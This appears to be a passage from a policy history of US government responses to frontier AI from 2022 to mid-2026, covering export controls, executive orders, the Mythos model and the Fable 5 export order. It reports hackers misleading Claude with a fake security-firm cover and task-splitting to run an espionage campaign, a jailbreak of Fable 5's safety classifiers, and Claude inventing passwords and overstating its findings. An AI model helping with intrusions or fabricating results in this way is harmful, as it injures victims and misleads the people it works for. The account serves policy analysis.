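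*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out the decisions of governments and labs, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and moves much of the country's computing power to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, the fictional leading American lab.

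*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary of the scenario, says that the US government "wakes up" in early 2027, possibly after seeing what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and then draws the labs into a relationship like that of a defence contractor. China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing American AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, the leading lab. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

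MIRI's governance researchers were less interested in predicting one path. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four, including a US national project, a world in which rival states sabotage each other's AI, and an international halt, which they favoured. They also listed events that might serve as warning shots:

- an autonomous AI system slowly accumulating resources;
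- a small disaster;
- highly capable AI systems in general;
- systems skilled in matters of national security;
- an AI system that tries to do something its developers did not intend, and fails.

Barnett and Scher did not say which of these would work, noting that evidence that convinces some people leaves others unmoved. They asked researchers to find out which warning shots would matter to which officials. They also worried that a government might respond by fixing only the problem behind the particular incident. Rather than wait for a real emergency, they suggested staging convincing demonstrations under controlled conditions, much as Eligible Receiver did for hacking in 1997.

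### Could the security agencies miss it?

Several of these forecasts assume that the security agencies cannot miss AGI, because noticing new sources of power is their job. People made this case at length in early 2025. It depends on five claims all being true.

*AGI would change the balance of power.* If an AI system invented weapons faster than people do, it could give its owner a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner expected such a system to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Sceptics mostly dispute the timing, which matters because an agency that expects AGI in 2060 can reasonably leave it to a later generation.

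One argument is that officials will see the evidence before AGI arrives, because AI has improved fairly steadily and they will see it write better software and find more security flaws each year. Yudkowsky replied that they would see the improvement but disagree about what it meant. He also pointed out that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and those people work inside the labs. Officials who read only published research could be months behind.

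Defence and intelligence analysts study rival powers, so they might see the danger from AI before elected politicians do. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) gives evidence for and against this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, recalls seeing a book on machine learning on Xi Jinping's shelf during a televised speech in 2018, which the department's leaders took as a clear sign of Chinese intentions. But he also says many people in Washington did not know AGI might be close, or did not believe it. He partly blames people in AI who had thought it dangerous to tell them. He compares the situation with Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001, when the government had the data but lacked the imagination to use it.

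Officials had also heard many companies promise to change the world. In the early 2020s, several labs said openly that they were trying to build AGI, while SpaceX planned to settle Mars and cryptocurrency firms hoped to replace national currencies. Governments mostly ignored these larger ambitions, which is usually sensible, and dealt with what was already happening, such as rocket launches and tax evasion.

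*The government has the power to act.* Export law covers technology with military uses, and the Defense Production Act gives the government broad powers over private industry. Officials might not need to use these laws. They could visit a lab, explain that their superiors wanted to follow its progress, and let the company infer what would happen if it refused. This is the strongest of the five claims, at least inside the United States. However, researchers and copied models can cross borders, and officials may be unwilling to accept the consequences of using their power.

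The people who made the case in 2025 left open whether the government would act in time, and Aschenbrenner expected its response to be late and clumsy. After Sputnik, new laws took ten months to a year. *Introducing AI 2027* has AI pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by early 2028. At the post-Sputnik pace, passing a new law would take about as long as that whole transition.

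"Cannot miss" is therefore too strong. If each of the five claims had an 85 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. The numbers are only an illustration, but somebody could similarly find every step likely and still expect the government to fail. The argument gives better reason to think that agencies will eventually pay attention than that they will do so soon enough.

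### Chips before chatbots

The first strong American measure came before most of these forecasts. On 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them.

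The rule covered a chip if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was equally fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later by dropping the data-exchange condition.

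Officials cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons and surveillance as the reason for the controls, so the trigger was a rival's advance rather than an accident or attack. In March 2021 a commission on AI and national security, created by Congress, had already recommended using export controls to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Existing law let the Commerce Department restrict exports, so the administration didn't need a vote in Congress.

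### A number in an executive order

ChatGPT let ordinary people try AI for themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, 334 days after the release of ChatGPT.

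Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that at Camp David Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and had come away with more to worry about. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, the film's influence is easy to overstate, since Biden's staff had already been working on the order for months and it ran to dozens of pages.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, so the threshold was about five times higher. No publicly known model had reached it. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences,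 such as DNA.

Companies also had to report any large computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout a training run.

The threshold resembled the alarm that Yudkowsky's reader had proposed, because officials chose the number in advance and nobody had to argue about whether a particular model was impressive. But the order set out no response to an alarming report, and it gave officials no authority to stop the training or the release.

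The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency, while Britain set up a similar institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release. On 24 October Biden signed a National Security Memorandum that made the institute the labs' main contact in government for voluntary testing. In it he also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities, the Energy Department to do similar work on nuclear and radiological risks, and intelligence agencies to help protect American AI from foreign spies.

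The following month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its leading recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The idea had appeared in a former lab employee's essays less than six months earlier, although the commission may well have reached it independently. Congress did not fund the programme.

In its last week the Biden administration published another export rule. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

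### Two events on 20 January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the requirement to report large training runs. He left Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI in place but told his national security adviser to review it along with Biden's other national security memoranda. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an action plan for American dominance in AI.

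Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had reported that the main training run for the underlying model, V3, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of buying the chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

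The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many politicians repeated the comparison. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. The United States did not respond to R1 with anything like the new agencies and education law it created in 1958 after Sputnik.

This was partly because people drew opposite conclusions from it. Critics of the chip controls said they had failed, since DeepSeek had succeeded despite them. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and had stopped selling to China after the 2023 revision. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the low cost was close to the normal trend and made the controls more important. By May, Beall was telling an audience that China's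 recent breakthroughs had erased the American lead.

R1 also exposed a weakness in Biden's threshold. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (learned numbers) a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. For V3 this gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. Even an American company would not have had to report a training run of that size. An alarm set by computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less.

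R1 did prompt some action. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April, 79 days after the release, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that runs trained models well. Trump reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December he said that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, in return for 25 per cent. By the end of the year, the chip export controls, the most forceful American policy on AI, were looser than when DeepSeek released R1.

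### A new name and an action plan

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with the labs but now concentrated on foreign models and on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

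Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July listed more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up AI or help American companies sell it abroad. It also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and assessing Chinese models. CAISI published a study of DeepSeek's models about two months later, judging them weaker than the best American models and far easier to turn to malicious use. The study let officials check claims about a rival for themselves, although it came eight months after the market panic.

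The US government put more money into buying AI than into supervising it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, whereas Congress had allowed the safety institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. On 24 November Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines its laboratories' computers and data so that AI can speed up science. He compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the order left the frontier labs in private hands and gave the government no new control over their models.

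### An intrusion run mostly by AI

Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, having noticed it in mid-September. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but China denied this.

The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, often making several requests a second. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at only four to six decisions in each attack. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret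 it had discovered, so the hackers still had to check its work.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. The hackers mostly used widely available tools, as the NSA's team had in Eligible Receiver, but this was a real attack. Aschenbrenner had listed autonomous hacking among the demonstrations that might frighten Washington. He had also thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside American labs would probably be a major factor, but these hackers used a lab's product instead of stealing its secrets.

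People immediately disagreed about what Anthropic's account meant. Senator Chris Murphy said that AI would destroy us unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted to regulate openly available models out of existence were manipulating him. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check its account. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, and Congress held a hearing in December. By the end of the year, no new law or executive order had followed.

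### Five signs at the end of 2025

| Sign of attention | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| The head of government acts | Yes, but Trump's orders were mainly meant to speed AI up |
| A named body is responsible | Partly: the Commerce Department controlled chips and CAISI tested models, but no body was in charge of frontier AI as a security matter |
| Money or staff | Some for testing, much more for buying AI |
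| Officials can test unreleased models | Yes, if the lab agrees |
| The state can compel | Yes over chip exports, but with no rule in force on training or releasing a model |

Washington had fewer rules for the labs than a year earlier, because companies no longer had to report large training runs. Any president could still use the laws behind that requirement, including the Defense Production Act. California had partly filled the gap. A state law signed in September, and due to take effect on 1 January 2026, required the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

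### Why the talk changed more than the powers

A rival's success tends to persuade a government to help its own companies. Many officials concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that American labs needed more electricity and fewer rules, a view the new administration already held. Safety rules for American labs would not have applied to DeepSeek, and many people thought they would help it. The obvious way to hold China back was to tighten the chip controls, but this would have reduced Nvidia's sales and complicated trade talks with Beijing.

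The espionage campaign was a better argument for supervising the labs, but it had few of the features that make an event hard to ignore. The public never learned the names of most victims. Anthropic had dealt with the intrusion two months before announcing it, so officials had no urgent decisions to make. The only detailed evidence came from a company that critics already suspected of exaggerating dangers to shape regulation. It was also unclear what new government power would have helped, since hacking was already a crime and Anthropic could ban the accounts without a government order. The chip controls of 2022 had followed no dramatic event, but officials had a prepared proposal and an agency with the authority to carry it out.

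The timing also makes the two cases hard to compare. Anthropic disclosed the campaign only 48 days before the end of 2025, and few of the earlier triggers had produced a major response that quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model 345 days before the end of the year, a longer period than the 298 days between Sputnik and the law that created NASA, so any similar effect should have shown by then.

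## A model that finds software flaws, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites labs to show such models to the government before releasing them. The National Law Review calls the order his administration's first direct response to the national security implications of advanced AI models. Trump's earlier AI orders covered subjects such as education, exports and challenging state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

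### What Mythos Preview could do

Any large program contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider take over the computer. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day if the developer does not know about it, because the developer has had no days to fix it. Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also work out how to exploit flaws, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

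At first, outsiders had to take most of this on trust, because manufacturers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws by the time of the announcement and Anthropic could not publish the unfixed ones without helping criminals. Security professionals working for Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and, in 89 per cent of them, gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

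Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with roughly 50 organisations, and on the day Trump signed the order Anthropic announced that it would expand to about 200, according to Mondaq. Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes its warning more believable. But it also brings publicity, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

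Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) independently checked the model within a week of the announcement. It had built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

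In an attack this long, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 3 times in 10 would have to succeed at each of the 32 steps about 96 per cent of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). A model that succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time would finish only about one attempt in 29. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain how a model can go from never finishing to finishing fairly often without a large improvement in skill.

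The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore showed that Mythos Preview could take over a poorly defended network by itself, but not whether it could do the same to a bank with a competent security team.

### The news reaches the Treasury

Financial officials were among the first to react. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington to discuss Mythos. FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the meeting as hastily organised and a sign that regulators now counted AI-driven attacks among the biggest risks to the financial industry. Finance ministers from other countries discussed the model that month at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings.

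On 21 April Senator Pete Ricketts asked Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, how he would prepare it for models like Mythos falling into the wrong hands. Warsh said it needed to be "on the front end of it". He also said that AI gave the United States a huge head start over its competitors, so he could take the danger seriously without sounding opposed to the industry.

Banks were well placed to pass on this kind of news. They depend on large amounts of old software, they share payment systems, and their regulators can convene their chief executives within days. A Treasury secretary also has regular access to the president, unlike the staff of a testing institute.

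The intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified networks as part of Project Glasswing, and the NSA told at least one senior member of Congress about the results.

### Senator Warner's statement

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA and usually hears from it in private. On 11 June, at another committee's public hearing, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said this information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

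None of the witnesses was in a position to confirm it. The four named in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a trade association and three research organisations. Much of the hearing was about other subjects. Senator Elizabeth Warren spent her time on chip sales to China and the debts of AI companies, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

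Twelve days later, an unnamed US official confirmed part of Warner's statement. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

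Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that finding a flaw is different from breaking in. Nobody has claimed that an outsider got in. The agencies were testing their own defences, whereas a foreign attacker would first have to reach networks that are generally kept separate from the internet.

Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that the statement should not be taken literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out that caveat. By then, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*, people on social media had turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. In a letter to the government that month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives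 wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but not "uniquely good" at it. They did not dispute the NSA's test.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the model quickly found real weaknesses in some of the government's most sensitive systems, which is narrower than Warner's. Rudd may have told Warner more than the official told the Associated Press, or Warner may have reduced a careful briefing to one alarming sentence. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models at the time, so he had a reason to put the claim in its strongest form.

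His statement can't have caused the executive order, which Trump had signed nine days earlier. The tests behind the statement might have, if the results reached the White House in time, but neither Warner nor the official gave a date for the tests.

### An order that Trump nearly signed in May

In the spring, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting compulsory. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

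By May the administration had dropped the compulsory version. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that the May draft, like the final order, ruled out licensing. The draft asked labs for access to their models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it that month but backed out, about two weeks before he signed the final order. According to EY, White House officials and people in the industry had worried that the draft would hold back innovation.

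The June order cut the 90-day period to 30 days. Mondaq calls this the most important change and a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. According to FedScoop, Bessent denied that anyone had scaled the order back and told Warner that it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety".

Some pre-release testing had begun before the order. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models. The order brought in the NSA and added a classified standard.

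### What the order set up

The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 30 days for most of the work on defending computers and 60 days for the arrangements with labs. The table lists the main tasks. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and essential services.

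| Task | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers | CISA | 2 July |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| A search for existing grants that could pay for AI that finds flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| A classified benchmark for AI's hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |
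| A voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The benchmark is a set of tests with a secret pass mark, and a model that reaches the mark becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, has only a consultative role.

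The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning of software for flaws, check which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. Without coordination, ten companies scanning the same program with similar models would find many of the same flaws and send its maintainers ten sets of reports. Companies take part voluntarily. Mondaq sees the decision to have the Treasury run the clearinghouse as a sign that the financial industry is expected to play a large part.

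In section 3, which covers the benchmark and the framework, Trump added that nothing there authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval of new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The National Law Review overstates the clause by describing it as an explicit prohibition on licensing.

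### One model, from submission to release

A hypothetical lab has trained a model called Heron and wants to give it to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 November and to the public on 1 December. The agencies finished their framework in August but did not publish it, so this example is based on the order alone.

In September the lab asks the government whether Heron counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA runs the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60 (the real figures are classified), and Heron completes 71. The director consults the three other officials and designates Heron a covered frontier model. If Heron had completed 58, the lab could have released it without giving the government any further access under the order.

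The lab then lets the government use Heron for up to 30 days from 2 October. The agencies promise to protect the lab's trade secrets and to guard against theft by their own staff. They can run Heron on government systems and pass the flaws it finds to the clearinghouse, which arranges repairs. Meanwhile, the lab and officials together choose the trusted partners, the banks and hospitals that will get Heron next.

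The trusted partners receive Heron on 1 November. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, although the Associated Press and others described them as coming before public release. The order sets no minimum time between partner release and public release, so Heron's extra month with the partners is the lab's choice. The order does not clearly provide for a lab that skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public.

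The cut from 90 days to 30 probably affects repairs more than testing. Suppose Heron finds 1,500 serious flaws in government software and staff can confirm and fix 20 a day. They would need 75 days to fix them all. In 30 days they would fix 600, leaving 900 open when the partners got the model, although staff could keep fixing them during November.

The lab could refuse to submit Heron without facing any penalty under the order. If the NSA concluded that Heron was too dangerous for anyone outside government to use, officials could ask the lab to wait, but they would need another law to force it to.

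### A secret standard

Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because a foreign government that saw it could learn which attacks American agencies can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects to how little outsiders would learn. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Engineers without security clearances might not learn why their own lab's model was designated. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and car safety, where companies can read the criteria and courts can review the decisions.

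The order does not rule out published summaries. But Hickok notes that within days of the signing, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. This makes the secrecy look like a wider policy rather than a precaution for one set of tests. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators sent a letter complaining about opaque standards and unanswered questions, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office.

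The choice of an agency to judge AI models revived the 1980s argument over whether the NSA or a civilian agency should set computer security standards. The case for the NSA is still much the same. It has the expertise, and it can test a model against systems that outsiders are not allowed to see. But it also gathers intelligence by exploiting flaws in other countries' software, so it has its own uses for a model that finds them. Hickok doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI.

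The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessment to government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on the AI labs for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would cost more and take longer, which is awkward when the access period lasts only 30 days, but it would add a second opinion while keeping the tests secret.

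### Choosing the partners

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model like Mythos first can repair its systems while its competitors wait. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its power to choose partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

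Anthropic was already in such a conflict because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The administration was asking for a say over who could use Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to keep contractors from using anything Anthropic made.

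Defenders of the order can reply that participation is voluntary, so a lab that distrusts the government can choose its own partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Mondaq doubts that refusing would be so easy, because a lab that stayed out would risk damaging its reputation and drawing closer scrutiny on national security grounds. As a simple remedy, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does, such as running a hospital network or a payment system.

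Voluntary access also leaves the government dependent on its relations with each lab. The NSA was supposed to judge the most capable models, but Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency lost access to Mythos in June, during a later dispute with Anthropic.

### Why this moved an administration opposed to regulation

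The order does not name Mythos, but most accounts treat the model as its cause. Mondaq also partly attributes the order to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for this kind of work. With two labs involved, officials could not dismiss the problem as one company's exaggeration or expect that company's good behavior to solve it.

The US government had done very little about the Claude Code espionage campaign, which was already over when Anthropic announced it. In April 2026 the danger was still ahead, because thousands of flaws were unrepaired and other labs would presumably build similar models. Each week of delay left defenders less time to repair the flaws before that happened.

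Officials could also check the claim by having their agencies look for holes in their own networks, as in Eligible Receiver. They could get any software flaws fixed without taking a position on whether AGI was near.

The remedy suited the administration's politics because it could be presented as stronger cyber defence and closer work with industry, and it did not require anyone to stop training or selling a model. Much of it was also ready, since President Biden had instructed the NSA to develop classified hacking tests and CAISI already had agreements with the labs. Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict quick action here, because there was a new problem, a partly developed proposal and a Treasury secretary willing to support it.

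Mythos led the administration to ask for early access in the order, but not to require it, and opponents of regulation got the access period cut by two-thirds. Trump assigned no new money and made the work subject to funds that Congress had already provided. Of the five signs of attention, the second changed most clearly, because the NSA's director was now formally responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough to matter.

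## The export order on two AI models, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defending computers, and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department used a 2018 export law, which the executive order had not changed.

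### A phone call about something else

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look useful for hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and UK AISI spent thousands of hours before the release looking for jailbreaks, which are ways around such safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

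Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a scheduled call with the White House on another subject. Officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models.

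Some officials were already uneasy about who would get Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

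### Friday 12 June

Anthropic and the government describe the day differently. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. Officials said they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI Model* describes about a day of discussions involving Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

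David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem, though Amodei had argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Ninety minutes was enough time to switch a model off but probably not to build and test a new safeguard, so withdrawing the model may have been his only practical option.

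Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for Americans as well.

### Eighteen days

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the danger, whether other companies' models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

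Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier which, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power to help test them.

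Anthropic also reported that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Anthropic was itself under suspicion when it ran the tests and chose the reviewer, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

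There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point. Officials looking at the same report saw a model with dangerous abilities and a weakness in its safeguards.

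### Does a prompt export anything?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

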